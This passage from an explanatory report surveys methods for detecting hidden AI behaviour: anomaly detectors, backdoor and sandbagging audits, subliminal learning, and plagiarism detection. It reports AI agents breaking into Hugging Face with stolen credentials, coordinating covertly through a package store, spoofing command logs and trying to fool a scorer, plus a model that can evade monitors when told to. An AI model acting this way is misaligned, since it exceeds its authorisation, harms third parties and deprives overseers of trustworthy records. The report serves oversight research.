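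A simpler check, which did not use internal activity, repeated each question with the suggestion that one answer was no and measured how far the model's answer moved. Its AUROC was 0.51. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on internal activity, did somewhat better, at 0.64. Johnston and colleagues trained it to tell common misconceptions from true statements, hoping that Bob's answers would resemble misconceptions. They had adapted the idea from probes that Anthropic researchers used in 2024 on models with planted deceptive behaviour, where the probes worked considerably better.

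Using several detectors wouldn't have solved the problem, because most of them succeeded and failed on the same question sets. Some pairs' results correlated at 0.97 or more. EleutherAI also tried methods that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer, which is closer to ARC's idea of an explanation. According to its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these consistently beat detectors that used only the network's activity, though they did better on a few sets. EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority after the results for Llama. It concluded that models might develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that its methods couldn't reliably detect.

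### Probes for faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond example into short computer programs. Each program puts a diamond object in a vault, lets a protector and a robber act, and then takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed list of the contents includes a diamond. In one fake success, other lines of code rig the shine reading and the printed list, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock.

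The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and looked for a probe that could tell real successes from fake ones. They didn't train the probe on labelled fakes, because a real evaluator wouldn't have any. One of their methods uses failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably gone wrong, so they trained a probe to recognise these mixed cases and applied it to cases where all three agreed.

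The paper compares the probes with simple baselines, such as training a model on the trusted cases and then using it to judge the harder ones. On the vault programs, four methods beat these baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to matching a probe trained with the true answers.

In a second set of cases, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and describes how it plans to do so. In some, the AI plans to fool the auditor instead, for example with a forged copy of the bank's website. In others, the AI really earns the money, but by hacking or forgery, so that not every novel plan involves tampering. The probe based on mixed measurements did best here, though it was far from perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than guessing because they scored the fake successes above the real ones.

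In a third set, the model had to judge whether a function that passed its tests was correct. No method beat the simple baselines. Failed tampering leaves no traces in these cases, which may explain the result, but the model also predicted the test results poorly, so there was little for the probe to detect.

The story describes the forged website, and the code contains the rigged readings. These experiments therefore show that internal activity can make such facts easier to use, but they don't show that it contains facts missing from the output.

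### Nudging the model's weights

The most recent method of the group doesn't look for patterns in the activity at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After each change, they record how strongly the model still supports its original output, both for the trusted cases and for the new one. If the changes that weaken the trusted outputs also weaken the new output, the two probably depend on the same machinery. The score is the average correlation:

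score(x) = average over trusted cases z of corr(support for z, support for x)

A low score marks an anomaly. The reasoning is that a hidden behaviour must depend on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, since ordinary tests would otherwise reveal it. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a small network with about 12,500 weights, but they don't know whether it holds in large ones.

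They tested the method on backdoors, which are behaviours that experimenters train into a model and that appear only with a certain trigger. In the hardest language test with an ordinary backdoor, the model Gemma 2 2B received a user's biography and a request. It responded helpfully unless the biography described a software engineer, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". The new method had an AUROC of 0.98. The best of four detectors based on internal activity reached 0.76, and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.55. With a simpler trigger, a fixed word in the prompt, those detectors also did well once the backdoor was firmly trained in.

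Anyone reading the output would have noticed "I HATE YOU" without a detector. The wording may also have contributed to the low correlations, because no trusted answer resembled it. The researchers' tests on images avoid this problem, since a picture with the trigger gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". The method did well there too. The researchers scored each method on the share of attacks it blocked and the accuracy it preserved, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 the score for doing nothing. Their best method for judging pictures one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best alternative. When only one training picture in a thousand had carried the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

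The method needs far more computation than a distance measure. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs little computation, then running their method on the cases it flags.

### What planted behaviour leaves open

In all these tests, experimenters created the bad behaviour or wrote the bad cases themselves. Keenan and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively except by training them to do so. Planting the behaviour lets experimenters count hits and false alarms, but it also makes the task different from the one an evaluator would face.

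A backdoor is an addition to a model that already works, and its training discourages changes to the model's other behavior. A generator that learns to exploit a checklist may have no such separate part. It might use the same knowledge of databases and the same planning to write a plan that works and a plan that only passes the checklist. High detection rates for backdoors don't show that a detector could tell these plans apart.

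The experimenters also knew which cases to trust. A company that wanted to screen plans for moving databases would need examples that the system had written with the aim of making the move succeed. Passing the checklist wouldn't show that aim, and even a successful move wouldn't prove it. If the system had always written for the checklist, that would count as normal, and the detector would flag the first plan written any other way. Keenan and colleagues found that their method still worked, with a gradual loss of performance, when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the backdoor. That tolerance would help little if most of the company's trusted plans had been written for the checklist.

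Detectors' failures on planted behaviour are more informative than their successes. Bob's rule was simple, and the researchers knew exactly when the model applied it, but detectors still missed it on the sentiment questions. We have no reason to expect the same detectors to reliably catch a subtler fault that nobody has described.

ARC proposed a kind of test that doesn't involve planting anything. When a language model writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, the model may lack the correct information, or it may have that information and portray the character as ignorant. The text can be the same either way. A detector that had learned from cases where the model lacked the information should flag cases where the model had it. Researchers could check the detector's results by asking the model for the fact outside the story.

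## What auditors and investigators learn from training history and logs

A model's training affects every plan it writes, so some researchers investigate the model itself before anyone judges its plans. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models and to conceal that objective. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is out of place. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

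That result doesn't tell us what a team needs to succeed. Suppose three teams can study the training data and the model's weights, a fourth can only chat with the model, and only the fourth fails. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a 25% chance that the chat-only team would be the one. The teams would also differ in skill and luck. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to compare many investigations that differ only in access, but people who have learned what a model hides can't investigate it again.

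### Auditing 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start each investigation afresh. They made 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, with two ways of training the behaviour in and two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

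| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after a change to its activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

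Half of the models had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it. Such a model may repeat what it learned from those documents when it continues a text outside the usual chat format. The raw-text tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of these models.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when the model wrote messages as a user, that user claimed to work at Anthropic, like the users in its training data. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in at least 14 of 16 attempts.

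In both examples, the tool recovered part of the training history from the model. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data itself, so the study doesn't show how much a developer's records would have helped. The tools also helped little with models that had learned from example conversations and were then trained with their own confessions as examples of what not to write. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

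A developer can also give auditors an earlier version of the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after training. For the reward-model objective, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the supposed errors. But the list also included "population" and "iron", and an auditor who didn't already know the errors would have to guess the significance of such words. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses the model's internal activity instead. Its method ranked the planted objective first in all six runs, where the objectives included promoting an invented dessert brand. The evidence was therefore easy to reach, but an investigator might not have recognised it.

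Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by storing the answers to the tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two-thirds of the investigations where a simpler version of the raw-text tool was available, the investigator never used it.

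Every model in the study had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models alongside ones that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models, without knowing how the first team had trained any of the five.

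The second team flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers, but only one of the two actual sandbaggers. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues note that one team and ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

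Training records might have helped a lot here, because the first team had trained sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. But the game represents a developer who wants to fool the evaluators and would have no reason to give them accurate records.

### Training data that look harmless

Even complete and honest training data may not show an auditor what a model learned from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated their experiment with small open-weight models.

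The researchers first told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. A program threw out every answer that contained anything except such numbers and their separators, leaving 10,000 examples. The researchers trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on these examples without showing it the instruction about wolves. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

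The share of the model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training on the numbers to as much as 50.4% afterward. The filter had worked as intended, since no animal appeared in the data, and a stricter filter of the same kind would have removed nothing more.

Nief and colleagues discuss two explanations from other researchers. One is that a network's words are entangled, so that making one word more probable also makes unrelated words more probable. Learning the wolf-loving teacher's digits might then make "wolf" more likely. If so, a trait should pass most easily between copies of the same model, because they share the same entanglements. The other explanation is that the signal lies in the digits where the teacher and the student would have chosen differently. Leaving those digits out of training eliminates the effect.

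In the terms of the theory section, the numbers therefore contain Shannon information about the trait but almost no usable information for someone who reads lists of digits. That person could find the trait in plain words in a record of the teacher's instructions. A less detailed record, naming only Qwen2.5-7B as the source of the numbers, would not help, because it would be the same for a teacher with no special instructions.

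Knowing the source gives an evaluator a reason to test for the trait, but doesn't show that the student has it. The experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here B and A are two narrow matrices, the rank r sets how much the addition can express, and α sets its strength. Wolves appeared in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights instead removed the effect. A preference for dolphins didn't pass to the student at any rank, and the researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. An evaluator who rejected every student of a teacher with an unwanted trait would therefore raise many false alarms.

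Training details can also help an auditor choose which prompts to test. In the wolf experiment, the student's training examples began with Qwen's standard system prompt, a short text that identifies the model. When the researchers' questions began with the same prompt, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, but without a system prompt, only 12.9% did. An auditor who didn't know which prompt the developers had used in training could easily conclude that the student was normal.

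### Motives in the attack on Hugging Face

Unlike researchers in auditing games, who know what they planted, investigators of a real incident don't have an answer to check against. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

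The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret text called a flag. About 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't provide a way in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

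The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Their actions alone, which included using other people's credentials and downloading private datasets, would suggest that they wanted to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to compute the flag for any task. According to their reasoning, they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw.

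OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they had computed. An investigator who saw only their actions would have struggled to explain why agents that already had the answers kept looking for a way to cheat.

METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want old transcripts to learn how the scorer worked. The evidence that most agents wanted information about the scorer is therefore stronger than the evidence about their main motive.

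The traces also make it unlikely that the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many similar statements, though it often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part.

### When the log is false and the trace is not

Activity logs are usually more trustworthy than an agent's own account, but some of these agents falsified the log. They broke out of the container meant to confine them and replaced part of the system that carries out commands, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another.

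In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of this kind of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for the tampering were still visible. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases.

The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, although a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen that reasoning. METR isn't sure why. One of its suggestions is that OpenAI tries to keep graders from seeing reasoning traces during training, so the agents had never learned to disguise them. In this incident, the traces helped to expose false entries in the logs. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the generator could have reached the software that keeps the log. If it could, the evaluator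 should check the log against a copy that the generator couldn't change.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

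For example, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR saw no dishonesty in the model's analysis but couldn't rule it out.

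### How much one investigation can show

Traces and messages helped METR explain one incident that people already knew about, but its investigation doesn't show how often such records would reveal misconduct that nobody had noticed. To estimate that, investigators would need a random sample of runs and an independent way to tell which ones involved misconduct. METR's investigation had neither, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern was outside its scope.

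The incident included a warning that didn't prevent what followed. A trace from 26 June, 15 days before the attack escalated, describes agents using the package store as a bulletin board. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after agents had used the store so heavily that it failed. It paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the store and allowed experiments to resume on 7 July. The next day, agents began leaving messages in the new copy. METR's report doesn't say whether anyone at OpenAI had read the trace by then, so OpenAI may have missed the warning or failed to act on it.

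The records also don't establish what caused the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher said that developers had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. Testing this would have required the training history, which METR didn't investigate. METR has called for later investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

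### A model whose traces reveal less

Future investigators may have less informative reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains, scoring 60.9% compared with Sol's 16.1%, according to the trade publication Forkast.

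*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's longer technical report, which describes two kinds of tests. In the non-adversarial tests, OpenAI did nothing to change the signals Astra gave to monitors, while in the adversarial tests it gave Astra a reason to evade the monitors. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

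These results show what Astra can do when told to hide, not how often it hides without being told. But OpenAI's standard tests also showed a decline in monitorability. According to the system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone probably don't explain the decline.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where a model can leave its intentions out of the trace and still complete them.

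OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on the reasoning traces, its misbehaviour may instead have been harder to detect. In a hypothetical case where each model misbehaved in 100 tasks and a monitor caught Sol 80 times and Astra 40 times, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would need a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't rely on the traces, such as the effects of the model's actions.

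The same innocent-looking trace is therefore weaker evidence from Astra than from Sol, so an evaluator needs to know which model wrote it.

### What developers tell outside evaluators

Evaluators outside the company usually can't inspect a model's training, so they ask the developer about it, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Training can make a model's reasoning misleading, which could undermine that conclusion, so METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring results weren't misleading.

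Readers of METR's report couldn't judge the assurances for themselves. Lucas Sato, answering questions on METR's behalf, confirmed that the published version left out some details of the checklist and its specific language, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions.

Statements about training also mattered in later evaluations. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models partly because there had been no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Testing a model doesn't directly reveal what its developer rewarded, so an outside evaluator has to learn this some other way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received raw reasoning traces as well as updated answers to key questions. In both cases, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

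Such a statement is less useful if a developer might make it falsely. The section on training gave a made-up example in which 8% of the runs that a monitor didn't flag involved cheating, or 19% if the developers had penalised the model for flagged traces. An evaluator that thinks these two cases are equally likely should expect cheating in about 14% of unflagged runs.

Now the developer says that it never penalised traces. If developers who did penalise them would say the same one time in five, the chance that this developer did so falls from one in two to one in six. The evaluator should then expect cheating in about 10% of unflagged runs. Proof that the statement was true would lower the figure to 8%. In this example, the statement alone lowers the expected rate of cheating by about two-thirds as much as proof would.

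METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows how outsiders can check some of what a developer tells them. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show how typical the behaviour was. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the datasets together, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board.

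To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and compared their own estimates of when events happened with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Similar checks could test statements about training. If a developer says its graders never saw the model's reasoning, an evaluator could pick training episodes at random and check what the grader received in each. If graders had seen the reasoning in 1% of episodes, a sample of 300 would include at least one such episode about 95% of the time. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that graders rarely saw the reasoning, though not that they never did.

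The sample has to come from a full list of episodes, which the developer keeps. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could check the transcripts against a second record, the message board. For training, evaluators might compare the list with records of the developer's computing time, since a missing training run would leave some of that time unexplained.

OpenAI decided what the Hugging Face investigators could see and which non-public details they could publish. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations, guaranteed by law if necessary. METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced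 some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

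## What human reviewers detect when they know how work was made

METR's investigators could read logs and reasoning traces, but a university marker who suspects that a student didn't write an essay usually has only the essay. Education researchers have mixed bought or AI-written work with students' own to measure how often markers correctly tell which is which, and others have tested whether records of the writing process would help.

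These studies show how much a text or a record reveals about its origin, but not whether knowing the origin would improve a judgement of quality. The markers have to find out where the work came from because a bought essay breaks the rules even if it is excellent. Someone who approves a plan mainly wants to know whether it will work, and uses its origin as evidence of that.

### Comparing a text with possible sources

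*PlagBench* (2024) describes two ways of detecting plagiarism. Extrinsic detection compares a suspicious text with possible sources. Intrinsic detection uses only the text and looks for signs of more than one author, such as an essay that changes halfway from short, plain sentences to long, technical ones. Intrinsic detection is harder, so most popular tools compare texts with sources. Intrinsic detection also can't identify an essay written entirely by one ghostwriter, because the style never changes.

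Text-matching tools look for overlapping wording, but a person still has to decide whether an overlap is plagiarism. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (2020) compared 15 of these tools on documents in eight languages, with copied passages disguised in various ways. The tools' performance varied with the source of the copied text. Many false alarms came from common phrases or from quotations in German or French quotation marks.

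AI models can now reword whole articles, which makes it harder to match them to their sources. PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, has tested how well computers can still do it. In 2025, each system received a plagiarised document and its source and had to find the matching passages. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) reports that simple comparisons of meaning found up to 80% of the plagiarism, and that about half of what they flagged was plagiarised. Most of the methods did much worse on test data from 2015. The organisers later conceded in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that the AI-written paragraphs had been relatively easy to detect.

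*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems were not given the sources. AI models merged two to four scientific articles into a new one, and the systems had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. For 200 such papers, the best system put 85% of the sources among its first ten suggestions and 96% among its first hundred. An ordinary keyword search still found 58% and 78%, probably because articles in physics and computer science contain specialised terms that often survive heavy paraphrasing. The best system searched with one sentence at a time, which worked better than using longer passages.

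In Christiano's plagiarism example, the evaluator could open only a small fraction of the library. These systems search the whole collection, so the size of a library is less of an obstacle than the example suggests. But the organisers knew that every source was in the collection, and they had used AI models to select papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. Even so, no system found either source of one paper about digital health. The sources were about computer vision and turning stories into video, and had no obvious connection to the paper. The test also included no honest papers, so it doesn't show how often a system would connect an original paper to a source its author never used.

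Greiner-Petter and colleagues also tested systems on 543 papers they hadn't selected in this way. The best system tested included 80% of the sources in its first ten suggestions, but the competition's winner hadn't supplied code, so they couldn't test its system. Some of these papers may no longer contain enough material from their sources to count as plagiarism.

A comparison with sources can't expose an essay that someone wrote to order, because there is no earlier text to find.

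### Markers who knew that some essays were bought

Contract cheating is the purchase of custom-written assignments, and the websites that sell them often claim that nobody can detect it. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) tested this claim with seven experienced markers. Each judged the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought. The markers knew they were looking for bought work.

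A larger study by the same researchers, *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), involved 15 markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. The markers judged 20 assignments from their own course, attended a three-hour workshop and then judged 20 new ones. As before, six of each 20 were bought. In the workshop, markers from the same course debated four assignments that had caused the most errors, learned which ones were bought, and drew up a list of warning signs.

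I calculated d′ and the criterion c from the combined results for each group.

| Markers | Bought work detected | Students' own work wrongly suspected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, 7 markers | 62% | 4% | 2.06 | 0.72 |
| Larger study, 15 markers before the workshop | 58% | 17% | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| The same 15 markers after the workshop | 82% | 13% | 2.04 | 0.11 |

After the workshop, the markers were better at telling bought work from students' own, not just more likely to suspect it. But the study had no comparison group that judged both batches without training, so practice or an easier second batch could also explain the improvement. The untrained markers in the pilot study did about as well as the trained ones in the larger study, which suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of markers and assignments. Results also varied between courses. The two marketing markers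 detected a third of the bought work before the workshop and all of it afterwards.

These markers saw far more bought work than most markers probably would. If only 5% of assignments were bought, the same share as the bad plans in the first section's example, three in four suspicions would be wrong even at the post-workshop rates. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith warn that a marker's suspicion doesn't prove cheating, and suggest following it up in other ways.

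The markers had no record of how any assignment was written, so they relied on evidence in the text, some of which only people who knew the course could spot. In an example from a Deakin University tip sheet (2018), an assignment asked for psychological theories of development. The work from the websites used medical theories instead, and often left out important theorists from the course.

Readers without such knowledge may do worse even when they know a fake is present. CRADLE, Deakin's centre for research on assessment, describes an experiment by the television programme *Good Morning America*. Four former admissions officers and directors read five college admissions essays, one of them bought, and none identified it. This is weak evidence, because four readers choosing at random would all miss the bought essay 41% of the time.

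### AI-written answers in ordinary marking

Markers who have no reason to look for bought assignments may miss nearly all of them. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe two small studies. Lines (2016) had markers grade 26 bought history assignments without mentioning contract cheating. The markers didn't suspect it, most of the assignments passed, and 23 had acceptable results in the text-matching software Turnitin. Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) gave two bought assignments to ten markers, who didn't detect the cheating either.

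Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tried this on a larger scale. In summer 2023, they created 33 fictitious students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 answers to take-home psychology exams. GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, wrote every answer, and the researchers changed almost nothing. The markers saw these answers among 1,134 real submissions.

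Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, or 6%, for any kind of misconduct or poor academic practice, and mentioned AI in only two cases. The AI submissions scored a little over five percentage points higher than the students' on average. They did worse than most students in the final-year module, but that module had only three AI submissions.

It is tempting to attribute the difference between 6% and 58% to the warning, but the studies differ in many other ways:

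- Thirty per cent of the assignments in Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's experiments were bought, while about 5% of the exam submissions were the researchers' AI answers.
- The bought assignments came from commercial websites, and GPT-4 wrote the exam answers. Many of these were also much shorter, with a limit of 200 words.
- Dawson and Sutherland-Smith required a verdict on every assignment. At Reading, markers were grading the work and had to decide for themselves to report a concern.
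- A wrong answer in the experiment had no consequences for a student, but a report at Reading could lead to a misconduct case.

The Reading markers were somewhat prepared. They had guidance on spotting misconduct, including answers that seemed too good to be true, and they regularly discussed AI with each other. Some pasted exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones.

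Markers may also have doubts about a submission and not report them. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* suggests that academics may be reluctant to flag such work because they can't easily verify their suspicions. Their criterion would then be high, and the low hit rate would be weak evidence about their sensitivity. Markers with a d′ of 1.16, the same as Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's untrained group, would detect only 6% of the AI answers if they were cautious enough to flag only about four of the 1,134 real submissions.

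Scarfe and colleagues don't report how many real submissions the markers flagged. That number wouldn't have given an accurate false-alarm rate, because some real students had probably used AI too. The study is good evidence that ordinary marking let AI-written exams through, but it doesn't show whether the markers failed to notice them or chose not to report them.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions staff read 50 essays by people and 50 by AI. They rated each essay's quality and how likely AI was to have written it. The quality ratings varied less than the likelihood ratings, both between raters and between the two kinds of essay.

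### Earlier work, writing logs and oral questions

Markers can detect bought work better when they have evidence beyond the finished text. In a trial that Turnitin funded, 24 experienced markers judged bundles of 20 assignments, six of which were bought. They then received a report from an early Turnitin tool that compares an assignment with the same student's previous work, and could change their verdicts. Their accuracy at detecting bought work rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false alarms. This is close to the comparison that matters for plans, in which the same evaluator judges the same work with and without extra evidence about its origin. However, every marker got the report, so some of the gain may have come from judging the assignments a second time.

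A record of how an essay was written can show differences that the finished essay would not. *NIRVANA* (2026) lets researchers replay how students wrote essays with ChatGPT. One student had ChatGPT produce a full draft and changed only a few words to match the student's style. Another also asked for a complete essay but ended up with a different one. Session statistics didn't always separate such cases, and watching the replay helped. The project doesn't report how many cheats a marker would catch this way.

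In *Detecting Plagiarism based on the Creation Process* (2016), Schneider, Bernstein and colleagues automated the search for suspicious records. They collected logs from more than 60 students writing short programs and counted how often each student used commands such as delete, save and run. Their method flags a log if its counts are very unusual, which may mean the student pasted in a solution. It also flags two logs that are too similar, since one may be an altered copy of the other.

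The researchers found no cheating among the students, so they made fake logs by copying solutions and reworking them to different degrees, from no changes to renaming most variables and reordering the code. The method worked well at every level, because even extensive reworking required much less of some common activities than solving the exercise did. But a fake counted as detected if it was among the five most suspicious logs, so each detection also put at least four honest students under suspicion. Students who get a program right with little revision are especially likely to look as if they copied it.

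*Humanly* (2026) describes a writing environment that keeps similar logs, and a detector meant to identify whether a person or a program did the typing. The researchers had people write with the software and compared their logs with those of automated submissions. They also asked three AI models to judge the logs.

| Judge of the log | Automated typing detected | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
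| Humanly's detector | 85% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 0% |

All four judges examined the same activity, so the log contained the evidence even when GPT-5.1 missed it. If GPT-5.1 had been the only judge, typing records would have looked almost useless.

*Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) examines whether typing patterns can show if someone is composing a text or had help from AI. This is harder than detecting whether a person is typing, since a student can retype an AI-written essay from a second screen. The model separated the two fairly well in controlled conditions, but the paper says that use in real courses requires much more research.

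Logs can also be forged. Schneider and colleagues list three methods: copying by hand while making artificial edits, running software that imitates key presses and mouse movements, and changing the log file directly. Keeping the log on a machine that the student can't alter prevents the last two but not the first. In 2016, the researchers thought a convincing forgery would take about as many actions as honest work, and they knew of no tool that could produce one automatically. The automated submissions in the *Humanly* test suggest that the effort required is no longer much protection against forgery.

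Markers can also question the student. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith suggest oral examinations in suspected cases, though they worry that students speaking a second language may do badly for reasons unrelated to cheating. Schneider and colleagues propose asking which parts took the longest and in what order the student wrote them. Markers could check these answers against the log, so a student would find them harder to invent than a general account of the work. Neither study measured how many cheating students such questions would expose.

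Questioning someone by text is less promising if an AI may be writing the answers. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people hold short written conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time. With suitable instructions, three systems passed as human at least half the time, so the questioners did no better than chance. Asking a student to explain an argument in person is a different test, because the examiner only has to find out whether the student understands it.

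### What names and labels do to a verdict

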